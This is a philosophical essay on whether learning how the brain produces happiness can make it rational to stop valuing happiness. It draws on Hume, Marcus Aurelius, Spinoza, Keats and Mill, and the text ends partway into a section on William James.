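# Whether it can be rational to give up happiness after learning how it is produced

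## The question and the terms it needs

A person who values happiness for its own sake may learn in detail how her brain produces it and then wonder whether to go on valuing it. This old philosophical question belongs partly to ethics, the study of what is worth having and doing, and partly to the theory of rationality, the study of how a person's beliefs, desires and actions should fit together and fit the facts. It also involves the philosophy of science, because the answer may depend on whether happiness is still real once it has been explained.

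"Happiness" here means pleasant feeling over time. Some writers use the word for a life that goes well as a whole, but a person can have one without the other. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies falsely believing she has solved it. She felt exactly the pleasure that real success would have given her. Philosophers disagree about how well her life went, but she was happy in the sense used here.

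The question might occur to someone like Ruth, who took a worse-paid job near the sea because living there makes her happy. She can give no further reason for wanting to be happy. In an evening course in neuroscience, she learns that her good moods depend on signals between groups of nerve cells, that a drug can set off some of the same signals, and that animals that enjoyed food and company tended to leave more descendants. Her walk on the beach the next morning feels as good as ever, but she pictures these mechanisms as she walks, and the goal she arranged her life around now seems arbitrary to her.

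Some philosophers think reactions of this kind are characteristic of the present age. In *Neuroexistentialism*, Flanagan and Caruso use the title word for an anxiety about what persons are, which they trace to the rising authority of the human sciences and its clash with an older, humanistic picture of people. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found no substantial reason in its preface or first chapter to believe that any such movement exists. But Ruth's question does not depend on how many people share it. Her unease might be a passing mood or a response to a good argument, and the way to find out is to write the argument down.

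### The argument from mechanism

1. Happiness is only the output of a physical process in the brain, a process that evolved because it helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. A state that is only the output of such a process is not worth having for its own sake.
3. So happiness is not worth having for its own sake.
4. A person who learns that something is not worth having for its own sake has good reason to stop valuing it for its own sake.
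5. So Ruth, who has learned this about happiness, has good reason to stop valuing it for its own sake.

The disputed step is premise 2, which moves from "this is how the brain produces it" to "this is not worth having". Neuroscience and evolutionary biology can support premise 1, but they cannot support premise 2 in the same way, because measuring nerve cells does not measure worth. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, people reason by means of mechanisms, but what makes something a reason is a logical relation and not merely a causal one. A complete account of how happiness is produced therefore gives Ruth no reason to stop valuing it unless a further claim connects that account to the value of happiness. Premise 2 is that claim, and it may be true or false.

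The word "only" in premise 1 is also ambiguous. It can mean that happiness involves nothing beyond the physical process, a factual claim that many philosophers and scientists accept. It can also mean "merely", which includes a judgment about what happiness is worth. Someone who accepts the factual claim and then reads "only" as "merely" has taken the disputed step without noticing.

Hooker rejects something close to premise 2. He imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more innocent pleasure. If that life is better for the person who lives it, he asks what best explains why. One explanation is that the extra pleasure must have come from extra friendship, knowledge or achievement, and that these made the life better. Hooker replies that pleasure doesn't need such a source. Its source "can be trivial or misconceived or merely physiological", as when someone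 satisfies a bodily urge. He concludes that pleasure itself benefits us. His argument is useful against the view that pleasure gets its value from its source. It is less useful to Ruth, because it relies on the judgement that the life with more pleasure is better, which she has begun to doubt.

Premise 2 also seems too broad. Ruth's curiosity, her love for her brother and her dislike of being fooled all depend on evolved processes in the brain. If premise 2 holds for happiness, it seems to hold for the objects of these attitudes too, unless a defender can say why the explanation of happiness is especially damaging.

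### Terminal and instrumental value

Ruth wants some things as means and others for their own sake. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where a long dispute over happiness took place, usually call the first kind of value "instrumental" and the second "terminal". Philosophers more often call the second kind "final" or "intrinsic". Hooker gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things with merely instrumental value.

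The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the two kinds of value in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate picks up the car keys to drive to a supermarket a mile away that sells it. The radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. This one fact removes the value of carrying the keys, opening the car door and driving there, because each mattered only as a step toward getting the chocolate.

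Facts about the brain could likewise give Ruth a reason to care less about happiness if she wanted it as a means. Suppose she cared about her good moods because she took them as a sign that her marriage was sound. If she learned that they mostly depended on how well she slept, she would have an ordinary reason to care about them less. The facts can't undermine a terminal value in this way, because she doesn't hold it for the sake of something else. This makes her case hard, and it makes it important whether she has described herself correctly. People cannot fully introspect their terminal values, which often conflict and change over time, according to the glossary of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on artificial intelligence. Ruth might discover that she had wanted a sound marriage all along, in which case the argument from mechanism would have led her to give up only a means.

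"Terminal value" is also ambiguous. On LessWrong it refers to a preference, so whether Ruth has happiness as a terminal value is a fact about Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself", so whether happiness has it is a fact about happiness. Premise 3 is about happiness, premise 5 is about Ruth, and premise 4 connects them. Someone who thinks that nothing has value independently of what people want will deny that Ruth could discover what premise 3 describes.

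### Three kinds of explanation

The evening course gave Ruth several explanations at once, and they threaten her value in different ways.

One kind of explanation describes what happiness consists of. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon called such explanations constitutive, and contrasted them with etiological explanations, which trace a thing's causal history. When a balloon expands over a fire, the etiological explanation is that the air in it grew hotter, and the constitutive explanation is that its molecules, now moving faster on average, strike the skin with greater force. A constitutive explanation of happiness would describe the parts of the brain whose joint activity makes up a pleasant feeling. Philosophers call a constitutive explanation a reduction when it leaves the thing explained in existence, just as the balloon is still large after we explain its size in terms of molecules.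 The word "output" in premise 1 is misleading here because it suggests a separate product, and there isn't one if the feeling consists of the brain activity.

Explaining what caused us to value happiness is different from explaining how happiness is produced. Perhaps Ruth believes that happiness is good because ancestors who pursued pleasant things had more children, and she would believe it whether or not it were true. This could be the basis for a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth. Such an argument would undermine her grounds for thinking the feeling good without changing the feeling itself.

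Whether the history of happiness can bear directly on its worth depends on what it is to value something for its own sake, which philosophers dispute. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) reports the traditional view that this means valuing the thing for properties it has in itself, in which case its origin cannot matter. Several philosophers have separated valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for such properties. For example, a man may treasure a letter for its own sake, with no further use for it, because of who wrote it. If happiness can have or lack value in this way, its evolutionary past might count against it. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, resists the separation and argues that each account of final value (the value a thing has for its own sake) either amounts to the classical notion of intrinsic value or fails as the basic concept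 of value theory.

In the remaining kind of explanation, which philosophers call elimination, happiness turns out not to exist as we supposed. A modern historian, for example, explains a witch trial by fear, gossip and torture, without supposing that there were any witches. The closest parallel in the literature on pleasure is an attack on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* calls the simple picture, in which pleasure is one uniform feature of momentary experience, obviously good in itself and attractive for that reason. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is ever an episode of conscious experience. He held that to enjoy digging is roughly to dig with one's attention on it and no inclination to do otherwise. Other philosophers soon rejected his theory of the mind, but many of them remained hostile to the simple picture.

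Recent science suggests that pleasure may divide into several biological kinds. That would refute part of the simple picture, but it would not show that pleasure doesn't exist, just as the discovery that "jade" names two different minerals did not show that jade doesn't exist.

### What Ruth would be giving up

"Giving up happiness" can mean losing the feeling, losing the desire for it, or losing the belief that it is good. A person can lose any one of these without losing the others. Ruth may enjoy a passing scent before she has wanted anything, and on a bleak day she may want to be happy but feel no pleasure. Most philosophers now think belief is separable too. People ascribe pleasure to infants and animals without ascribing judgements to them, which counts against the ancient Stoics' view that pleasure involves judgement. Adults also enjoy things they consider worthless. Aristotle compared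 this to perception, since pleasure makes something appear good much as a visual illusion makes a line look longer, and the appearance can persist in someone who knows better.

The argument from mechanism concludes that Ruth should stop *valuing* happiness, which concerns her desire and belief, but not that she should get rid of the feeling. Even if happiness is not worth having for its own sake, it may be harmless or useful for other things, so anyone who wanted to take a drug that flattened their moods would need a further argument.

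Ruth's enjoyment of the beach may not be open to rational criticism at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports that some philosophers apply charges of incoherence only to states that respond to judgement, such as beliefs and intentions, and not to states such as perceptions. If pleasure is like perception in this way, her enjoyment cannot clash with her opinion of it as two of her beliefs can clash. A decision to blunt the enjoyment would still be open to criticism, because she can have reasons for a decision. Desire is harder to classify, because some desires, such as her desire to move nearer the sea, respond to argument, while others, such as hunger, do not.

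### Three senses of "rational"

The word "rational" has its own ambiguity, and Ruth can get different answers from it on the same facts.

"Rational" can mean serving the ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a family of desire-based theories, on which a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present desires for things she wants for their own sake. Ruth's strongest such desire is for happiness. Giving it up would serve that desire badly, and nothing in the neuroscience course changes this. She might have a stronger desire to finish a book that her pleasant evenings keep delaying, but then her reason for giving up happiness would be the book, not anything she learned about nerve cells.

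Learning how happiness is produced can still correct Ruth's choice of means. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who wants a gin and tonic and does not know that the bottle in front of her contains petrol. Whether she ought to mix the drink depends on whether we judge by her circumstances as she believes them to be, in which case she should, or as they are, in which case she should not. Ruth's equivalent might be a drug that strengthens wanting, the pull towards a reward, but not liking, the pleasure in it. Once she knows how the drug works, she will avoid it for the sake of happiness.

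"Rational" can also mean coherent. Suppose Ruth comes to believe premises 1 and 2 but still believes that happiness is worth having for its own sake. These three beliefs cannot all be true, so it is irrational to hold them together, just as it is irrational to believe that great cooks never overcook eggs, that you are a great cook, and that you have just overcooked the eggs. Her friends can agree that her beliefs are inconsistent even if one thinks happiness is the highest good and another thinks it is worthless. They will disagree about which belief she should drop, and they cannot settle this by appealing to coherence alone, because dropping any of the three would restore it. If she never accepted premise 2, she has no inconsistency to fix, however much neuroscience she learns.

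The third meaning is responding correctly to reasons. In this sense, it is irrational to bet one's savings on a horse race, even for someone whose attitudes fit together perfectly. Whether it is rational to give up happiness then depends on whether premise 2 is true, or at least whether the evidence supports it. It also depends on what the person has learned. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois is about to eat a piece of fish that she doesn't know contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational to eat it. If the mechanism of happiness is a reason against valuing happiness, Ruth was in Lois's position before her course, but afterwards she no longer had the excuse of not knowing.

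Philosophers dispute how these senses relate. Broome uses "rational" only for coherence, while Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend two deeply distinct kinds of rationality, coherence and reasonableness. On a desire-based theory, reasons come from what a person wants, so what Ruth has reason to do depends on what would serve her ends. On a value-based theory, reasons come from what is worth wanting, so an end can be mistaken however strongly she holds it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that a passion can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, and that even then the fault lies in the belief. On this view, an account of what happiness consists of gives Ruth no reason to fault her desire, unless the desire depended on a false idea of what happiness is.

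Suppose that happiness is worth having, and that Ruth accepts premise 2 because a lecturer stated it with great confidence. She stops valuing happiness, so her attitudes are now coherent. But she has responded badly to the reasons there were. Her choice also poorly served her strongest desire at the time, though she no longer has that desire. If she had accepted premise 2 and kept valuing happiness, she would have been incoherent but right about the value of happiness.

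## From Marcus Aurelius to Hume: analysis used to weaken pleasure

Ruth's neuroscience course weakened her attachment to happiness by accident, but Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher and Roman emperor from 161 to 180, deliberately tried to produce a similar effect in himself. In a private notebook, now known as the *Meditations*, he practised describing pleasant things so that he would care less about them.

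In *Meditations* 6.13, Marcus Aurelius tells himself that the rich dishes before him are the dead bodies of a fish, a bird and a pig, that Falernian, a celebrated Italian wine, is a little grape juice, and that his purple robe is sheep's wool dyed with the blood of a shellfish. He then describes sex as the rubbing of an entrail, followed by a convulsive discharge of mucus. George Long's translation omits this description, but A. S. L. Farquharson's *The Meditations of the Emperor Marcus Antoninus* (1944) includes it. Marcus believes that such descriptions reach the things themselves, and he resolves to use them throughout his life on whatever seems most worthy of approval.

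In *Meditations, 11.2*, Marcus Aurelius also divides a pleasure into parts. He separates the melody of a pleasing song into single sounds and asks of each whether it masters him, which he would be ashamed to admit. He recommends the same treatment for dance movements and for the pancratium, a Greek combat sport that mixed boxing with wrestling. In everything "except virtue and the acts of virtue", he writes, one should look at the parts and so come to value the thing little.

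The exercise rests on the Stoic view that our judgements about things disturb us, not the things themselves. If a man craves Falernian wine because he judges it a great good, a description that makes the judgement hard to sustain should weaken the craving. Sellars (2021), in *Marcus Aurelius and the Tradition of Spiritual Exercises*, explains these passages as attempts to undo excessive valuing, and adds that Marcus also prized seeing objects as they are for its own sake. Sellars traces the practice to earlier teachers, among them the Stoic Musonius Rufus, who held that a student should first learn the proofs that apparent goods are not real goods, then practise until the proofs came to mind when he needed them.

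Marcus thought philosophy had already settled whether wine is good, and he was therefore trying to hold on to its conclusion when he wanted a drink. Someone without the Stoic theory could agree that Falernian is grape juice and still want it, since it tastes the same under either name. The description of the robe may accomplish more, because people prized purple largely as a mark of rank, and nothing in the wool or the dye makes its wearer a better man. The melody's charm depends on the order of its notes, which Marcus removes by considering each note separately.

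Most of Marcus's descriptions also concern the objects that please us rather than the pleasure itself. "Dead fish", for example, describes the food and not the enjoyment of eating it. Only his line on sex comes close to describing the bodily process that occurs during the enjoyment, which makes it the nearest ancient parallel to the argument from mechanism.

### The exemption for virtue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* explains why Stoics exempt virtue from this kind of analysis. They hold that only virtue is good and that everything else makes no difference to whether a life goes well. Virtue is exempt because the analysis corrects overvaluing, and a Stoic cannot overvalue the only real good.

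Yet the technique works as well on virtuous acts as on dinners. Suppose a man returns a lost purse. An arm extends, some fingers open, and a piece of stitched hide containing metal discs passes to another hand. None of these movements would inspire admiration by itself. If dividing a song into parts shows that it has little value, dividing this act should show the same about honesty.

Marcus could draw a reply from the chapter just before the one on melody. In *Meditations* 11.1, he says that the rational soul values nothing more than itself and attains its end wherever life happens to stop, whereas a dance or a play is incomplete if cut short. A man who dies while reaching out to return the purse has already chosen to return it, and for a Stoic the choice is what counts. So virtue can survive being divided in time, but a melody cannot, because three of its notes are not yet the melody.

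This is a real difference, but it doesn't separate virtue from pleasure. Aristotle said that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at any moment. If rain ends Ruth's walk after five minutes, she has still had five pleasant minutes. A pleasant feeling would therefore qualify for the exemption too, even if a song did not.

Completeness also doesn't help against the other half of the method, the physical description. Marcus could rightly object that an account of arms and fingers omits the intention that made the man's act honest. But a musician can likewise object that a list of sounds omits their order, and Ruth can object that a diagram of nerve cells doesn't convey how it feels to be happy.

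In Meditations 3.11, which Sellars quotes, Marcus breaks a thing down and also asks what use it has in the universe and what value it has for the whole and for human beings. A Stoic can use that question to defend exempting virtue, by arguing that virtue serves a rational community and fine wine does not. The exemption is then principled, but it depends on a theory about what human beings are for, and dividing things into parts does nothing to support it. An opponent who thinks that innocent pleasure is part of a good human life could ask the same question and exempt pleasure as well.

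### Spinoza on understanding an emotion

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza also recommended knowledge as a remedy for the emotions, though he expected a different effect. He opens the fifth part of his *Ethics* by rejecting the Stoic belief that we can govern our emotions absolutely. In the third proposition of that part, he claims that an emotion which is a passion stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it.

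In Part III of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines an emotion as a change in the body's power to act, together with the idea of that change. If we are the adequate cause of the change, meaning that our own nature is enough to explain it, the emotion is an activity. Otherwise it is what Spinoza calls a passion, and the mind is passive. For example, a man whose spirits rise because a stranger flattered him undergoes a passion.

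Spinoza argues that an emotion stops being a passion once we form a clear idea of it. He holds that a passion is a confused idea, and that a clear idea of an emotion differs from the emotion only in how we conceive of them. So when the idea becomes clear, the emotion is no longer confused. The proof may seem too quick, since a passenger can know exactly why he fears flying and still be afraid. But Spinoza also says that the better we know an emotion, the more we control it. He later allows that knowledge may not destroy the passions completely, and claims only that it makes them a very small part of the mind.

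Spinoza's account of what the emotion turns into matters more for Ruth. He holds that the same appetite can be passive or active. For example, he thinks everyone wants other people to live as they themselves do. This desire is a passion, called ambition, in someone who does not live by reason, and a virtue, called piety, in someone who does. Understanding makes the desire active without removing it.

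Spinoza also treats pleasure and pain unequally. He says that a pain ceases to be pain to the extent that we understand its causes. Understanding does not end pleasure in this way, and he claims that anyone who clearly understands himself and his emotions feels pleasure in doing so. He does think that understanding can destroy love, which he defines as pleasure accompanied by the idea of an external cause, because it can separate the pleasure from that idea. Ruth might stop thinking of the sea as the source of her happiness once she saw how much her happiness depended on her own body and history. She would then love the sea less, in Spinoza's sense, but she would not have found any fault with being happy.

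Spinoza gives advice that conflicts with Marcus's dinner exercise. He says that a man who chases honour too keenly should think about its right use, not its emptiness. He adds that those who complain most loudly about the vanity of the world covet it most, like the poor miser who never stops talking about the vices of the rich. This is an observation about character, not a proof, but it is a reason to be suspicious when someone says that analysis has cured him of wanting things.

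Spinoza's view helps distinguish being less controlled by a feeling from finding it worthless. Ruth may notice that she has been refusing invitations inland because she is afraid of losing a good mood. If she traces the fear to its causes and begins to accept the invitations, her good mood controls her less, but she may value happiness as much as ever. Conversely, a gambler may despise the thrill of the tables and still go back every Friday. In the passage on melody, Marcus asks whether each note *masters* him and then concludes that he will *value* the melody little. This doesn't follow, because a person can value something highly without being mastered by it.

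### Hume's "The Sceptic"

David Hume attacked exercises of this kind in "The Sceptic" (1742), later reprinted in his *Essays, Literary, Moral and Political*. It is the last of four essays, in each of which he writes as a representative of a different philosophical outlook. Hume warned his first readers that in these essays "a certain Character is personated" (Stuart-Buttle, *'The sentiments of sects'*), and Duplessie, in *The Reformation of Philosophy and the Cultivation of Taste*, asks whether the title "The Sceptic" names the essay's topic, its author's stance, or both. The essay's views may therefore not all be Hume's own, though he defended several of its main claims elsewhere in his own voice.

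Hume's sceptic begins from the principle that nothing is valuable or despicable in itself. Things get these qualities from the makeup of human feeling, just as one animal relishes a food that another loathes. Euclid explained every property of the circle, he says, but never mentioned its beauty, because beauty is the effect of the figure on a mind that can feel it, not something in the line. Similarly, a mathematician who read Virgil only to follow Aeneas's voyage on a map might understand every word of the poem and miss its beauty completely.

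If this is right, examining a thing's properties would not reveal its value, so finding no value there is no evidence that the thing is worthless. Marcus found nothing in the single notes or the grape juice to justify his enthusiasm, but that did not show that music or wine was worthless. The same applies to looking for the value of happiness in nerve cells.

The sceptic also concludes that a person's enjoyment depends on his passion and his success in satisfying it, not on the worth of what he pursues. A girl dressed for her first dancing-school ball may be as completely happy as a great orator at the height of his triumph. Showing her that the ball is trivial would not show that she was any less happy.

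Hume argues in a footnote that beauty and virtue depend on human feeling but are no less real than colours. Natural philosophers of his time held that colours lie in the senses and not in bodies, and people did not think less of dyers and painters when they heard this. Hume adds that human senses and feelings are uniform enough for us to reason together about colour and beauty, and to let both influence how we live. Since the discovery about colour did not change how people act, he asks why a similar discovery about morals should.

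Hume's comparison with colour is good up to a point. Someone who learns that redness depends on eyes has no reason to stop preferring red curtains. The comparison is weaker for someone who valued a thing *because* she thought its worth was independent of anyone's feelings. She has lost a belief that her valuing depended on, as a collector would if he cared only for colours that exist in the objects themselves. Few people choose curtains this way, but some may well think about virtue or happiness this way. Hume's footnote shows that the discovery need not disturb us, but not that it can never reasonably disturb anyone.

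The sceptic also says that no argument can directly change what we value. A philosopher can only point out circumstances we had overlooked. If a man values his diamond chiefly for its rarity, news of a large new mine might lessen his delight. But philosophers' reflections are usually more remote. We would have thought of the natural and obvious ones without their help, and we cannot keep the others in mind long enough for them to affect us. The sceptic compares them to a lover's attempt to cure his passion by looking at his mistress's skin through a microscope. The lover will see how coarse it is, but then he will remember how she looks across a room. Hume aims the comparison at Seneca and Epictetus, Stoics of the century before Marcus, but it applies equally to Marcus's reminder that his food is a dead fish.

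Suppose, though, that someone practises hard enough for the reflections to take hold. Then, says the sceptic, they will do too much. They are general, and apply to all our affections, so we cannot direct them against the vicious ones only. They "spread an universal insensibility over the mind", much as destroying the nerves ends pleasure along with pain. He runs through some examples:

- Philosophers tell us not to be angry with a malicious man, since we are not angry with an ape. But if vice is as natural to people as malice is to apes, a man need feel no remorse for his own crimes.
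- The French writer Fontenelle thought that astronomy would destroy ambition by showing how small the earth is. If it could do that, Hume replies, it would destroy patriotism too.

The second example applies to one of Marcus's favourite exercises, which Sellars calls "the view from above". Marcus imagines looking down on armies and law courts, but also on weddings and births, until they all seem small. He wanted his exercises to reduce luxury and vanity but leave justice and public duty as they were. Hume objects that Marcus could succeed only by protecting justice from the treatment he gave everything else. The exemption in 11.2 protects it in this way.

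Hume also notices that such reflections can backfire. The thought that life is short and all projects perish should humble every passion, but lovers of pleasure can just as well use it to argue that, since nothing matters much, we may as well enjoy ourselves. In another footnote, he remarks that the sceptic's pessimism perhaps goes too far, and he lists reflections that may strengthen a temper already gentle and thoughtful. One is that envy is pointless because every condition of life has its hidden troubles.

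The complaint about insensibility concerns the effects of the reflections, not their truth. A person who believed that every pleasure and loyalty was worthless would not have to change her mind because the belief made her listless. But the complaint does count against Marcus, who wanted to keep virtue, and against Ruth if she expects to lose only her attachment to happiness.

### When a passion is unreasonable

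A few years earlier, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had asked whether an attachment like Ruth's is open to rational criticism at all. In the chapter *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he sets out to refute the old view that reason and passion are in combat and that reason ought to win. According to Mattey's commentary on the chapter, the Stoics were the most prominent defenders of this view.

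Hume argues that only ideas that represent something can be true or false, and that a passion represents nothing. He says that when he is angry, his anger refers to no further object, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall doesn't. A passion therefore cannot contradict the truth, so Hume finds fault only with the false beliefs behind it, about what exists or which means will work. Without such an error, a man who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch does not act against reason, and neither does one who knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater. Christine Korsgaard later questioned whether this leaves room for any genuine failure of practical reason. Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), warns against reading such remarks, or the famous line that reason is the "slave of the passions", as a rejection of reason or morality.

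Hume gives an example that also applies to happiness. He longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. When someone convinces him that it does not, the longing stops at once, with no struggle between reason and passion. Suppose instead that the fruit does taste excellent, and a botanist explains which sugars and acids are responsible. Hume has made no mistake about the fruit, so he has nothing to correct. Likewise, a neuroscience lecture on happiness explains why Ruth's walks feel good, which presupposes that they do.

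Some false beliefs would make a difference. If Ruth had wanted her good moods because she took them for messages from her dead father, the lecture might end the desire. If science showed that there was no such feeling as happiness, her desire would rest on a false belief about what exists, and Hume could fault that belief. Or she might only think that happiness consists of something simpler than it does. Hume's fruit example suggests that such a mistake matters if correcting it ends the desire. If she understands the correction and still wants to be happy, her desire did not depend on the mistake, and Hume would say that reason has no grounds to condemn it.

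Hume can also explain why Ruth experiences her doubt as a demand of reason. Some passions are so calm that we know them mainly by their effects and easily mistake them for reason. His list includes benevolence, the love of life, and a general appetite for good. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he says that what people commonly praise as reason is only a general and calm passion that takes a distant view of its object. On this account, if the lecture weakens Ruth's wish to be happy without correcting any false belief behind it, some other desire must be opposing the wish, perhaps a quiet pride that makes her dislike being at the mercy of her own chemistry. She may decide to act on that pride. But the lecture has not shown that she should, and her pride depends on her brain as much as her happiness does.

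## 1819 to 1943: whether explaining a feeling destroys it

Hume argued that an explanation of happiness gives Ruth no reason to stop wanting it unless the explanation corrects a false belief. But the explanation might still end her happiness if understanding a feeling tends to destroy it. John Keats asks in his narrative poem *Lamia* (1819), "Do not all charms fly / At the mere touch of cold philosophy?"

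"Philosophy" then included natural science, and Keats's example is the rainbow. He writes that it was once "awful", in the old sense of inspiring awe, but now we know its woof and texture, as if it were cloth, and it has joined "the dull catalogue of common things". Keats had Isaac Newton's optics in mind. At a dinner in December 1817, he had agreed with the essayist Charles Lamb that Newton had destroyed the poetry of the rainbow by reducing it to the colours of the prism.

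Keats may mean that people who know optics stop feeling awe when they see a rainbow. This psychological claim could be true of some people and false of others. He may also mean that the rainbow no longer deserves awe, as the phrase "common things" suggests. But if the rainbow never deserved awe, a person who stops feeling it has corrected a mistake and has nothing to mourn. Keats does mourn the awe, so he seems to think it was worth having. His complaint doesn't support the argument from mechanism, because he still values the pleasure he says science took away.

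Keats could answer that the rainbow deserved awe only while it was mysterious. If so, it did lose something valuable when it was explained. But Ruth valued happiness for how it felt, not for being mysterious.

The story of *Lamia* is also a poor analogy for explaining the rainbow. Lycius, a young man of Corinth, is about to marry Lamia, a serpent in the form of a woman. She begs him not to invite the old philosopher Apollonius, but Apollonius comes anyway and stares at her, and she melts into a shade. Lycius had a false belief about whom he was marrying, so Hume could easily explain why the truth ruined the wedding. A student of optics who learns that raindrops bend and separate sunlight still sees the coloured arc. Ruth's course was like the lesson in optics, unless it showed that there is no such feeling as happiness.

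### Pleasures made by habit

Ruth's course explained pleasure itself, whereas optics explains an object that gives pleasure. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had learned a theory of pleasure by the age of twenty and came to believe that it accounted for his loss of nearly all pleasure.

In the fifth chapter of his *Autobiography*, published in 1873, Mill says that from the winter of 1821, when he first read the reformer Jeremy Bentham, his object in life was "to be a reformer of the world". He congratulated himself on placing his happiness in something durable and distant. He could always make some progress towards it but never use it up by complete success.

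In the autumn of 1826, Mill was in what he calls a dull state of nerves, in which things that usually give pleasure become insipid. He asked himself whether it would bring him great joy and happiness if all the changes in institutions and opinions he hoped for could happen at that instant, and found that it would not. He had expected to find all his happiness in pursuing this end, and if the end had lost its charm, he could not see how the means could interest him again.

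Neither sleep nor company helped Mill. He went on working, and even gave speeches at his debating society, but he did so mechanically and later remembered almost nothing of them. He told himself that he could not bear such a life for more than about a year.

His education supplied an explanation. His father and his other teachers held that we come to love or hate things because teaching or experience has led us to associate them with pleasure or pain. On this theory, a good education teaches people to associate pleasure with whatever benefits people in general. For example, if adults praise a boy every time he helps a stranger, the thought of helping eventually pleases him even when nobody is there to praise him.

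Mill now thought that his teachers had overlooked the effect of analysis on such a boy. Analysis separates ideas that have only happened to go together. The boy may notice that his pleasure in helping a stranger came from the praise, and that helping didn't have to please him. Analysis also strengthens associations that match real connections in nature, because the more clearly someone understands why fire burns, the more firmly he connects fire with burning. Mill concluded that analysis favours prudence, but is "a perpetual worm at the root both of the passions and of the virtues".

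Mill exempted pleasures that are "purely physical and organic". No one has to be taught to enjoy a fire after coming in from the snow, so analysis has no learned connection to break. But Mill was convinced that bodily pleasures alone could not make life desirable. The theory therefore threatened the pleasures he thought mattered most, such as sympathy with other people and delight in the general good. He had heard, and believed, that these were the surest sources of happiness, but the belief did not produce the feelings.

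About six months into the crisis, Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel and reached the passage where Marmontel's father dies. The family is in distress, and the boy suddenly feels, and makes them feel, that he will be everything to them. Mill wept, and he no longer thought that all feeling was dead in him. Over time he began to enjoy sunshine, books, conversation and public affairs again, though he had several relapses.

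Mill's account of the cause is doubtful, because the dullness came before the question and he formed the theory after both. A young man already low in spirits might well blame his habit of analysis. His description also suggests a general loss of enjoyment, which included the pleasure he had felt in music since childhood. His theory says analysis does not weaken bodily pleasures, so if those faded too, analysis can't have been the whole cause. Marmontel did not refute anything Mill believed about association. Mill's pleasures came back while he still had his analytic habits, so those habits were not enough to keep them away. One man's history cannot show how often explanation dulls enjoyment, which psychologists have since tried to measure.

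Even if Mill was right about the cause, he would have shown only that analysis can remove certain pleasures, not that those pleasures were worthless. If Ruth learns that she loves the beach because of childhood holidays, her love may or may not fade. Either way, the holidays are not evidence that her walks were less pleasant than she thought.

The theory is also hard to use against the view that happiness is a terminal good. It explains how people come to value other things by associating them with pleasure, but it doesn't trace the value of pleasure to an association with something else. Analysis could therefore separate pleasure from helping strangers or reforming Parliament, but it would have no such association to break in the case of pleasure itself. This fits Mill's account of his own convictions. He despaired because he could not get happiness, but he says he never wavered in thinking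 that it is "the test of all rules of conduct, and the end of life".

He did change his view of how to become happy. He decided that people are happy only if they have their minds fixed on something other than their own happiness, such as other people's happiness or an art pursued for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so", he writes. He thought this was the best theory for people with only a moderate capacity for enjoyment, which in his view meant the great majority of mankind.

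This is a claim about attention, which Ruth could easily confuse with a claim about explanation. On the morning after her class, she pictured nerve cells while she walked. If the picture spoils a walk, that may be only because it takes her mind off the sea, as worrying about her tax return would. She could stop picturing nerve cells on her walks and still believe everything she learned in class. Mill's advice also shows that a person can value something for its own sake and still have good reason not to aim at it directly.

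### The cloud at sunset

Mill found more lasting help in the autumn of 1828, when he read Wordsworth. He had already tried Byron, whose heroes were as weary of life as he was. Wordsworth's poems described states of feeling, and thought coloured by feeling, in the presence of natural beauty. Mill says his delight in them proved that, with this kind of cultivation, he had nothing to fear from even the most settled habit of analysis. He kept that habit but came to think it needed others beside it.

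Mill's friend John Roebuck disagreed. Roebuck loved music and painting, but he thought that cultivating feelings through the imagination only cultivated illusions. Mill replied that the emotion an idea excites is a fact and implies no mistake about the object. He could feel intensely the beauty of a cloud lit by the setting sun and still know that the cloud was water vapour, subject to physical laws. Feeling that beauty made him no less likely to act on those laws when he needed to than if he could not tell beauty from ugliness.

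Mill used the cloud to answer the charge that feeling distorts knowledge, but the example also bears on Keats's fear that knowledge destroys feeling. If a man can feel the cloud's beauty while knowing what it is made of, then knowledge does not always destroy the feeling. The physicist Richard Feynman later said much the same of a flower. Knowledge may still destroy the feeling in some people, and Mill could hardly deny this, since he had once thought it was happening to him.

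Roebuck's charge of illusion would apply to Ruth's good moods only if they misrepresented something, for example by including the thought that the sea is looking after her. A merely pleasant feeling represents nothing, as Hume said of the passions, so the facts about nerve cells cannot contradict it.

### Bodily causes and the worth of a feeling

Ruth might reply that even if the feeling of happiness contains no mistake, its causes are the problem. The American psychologist and philosopher William James faced the same objection to religious feeling. In the first of the lectures that became *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, given in Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902, he warned his audience that he would discuss saints and visionaries as a psychologist, including their nervous symptoms. He expected some listeners to suspect him of trying to discredit religion.

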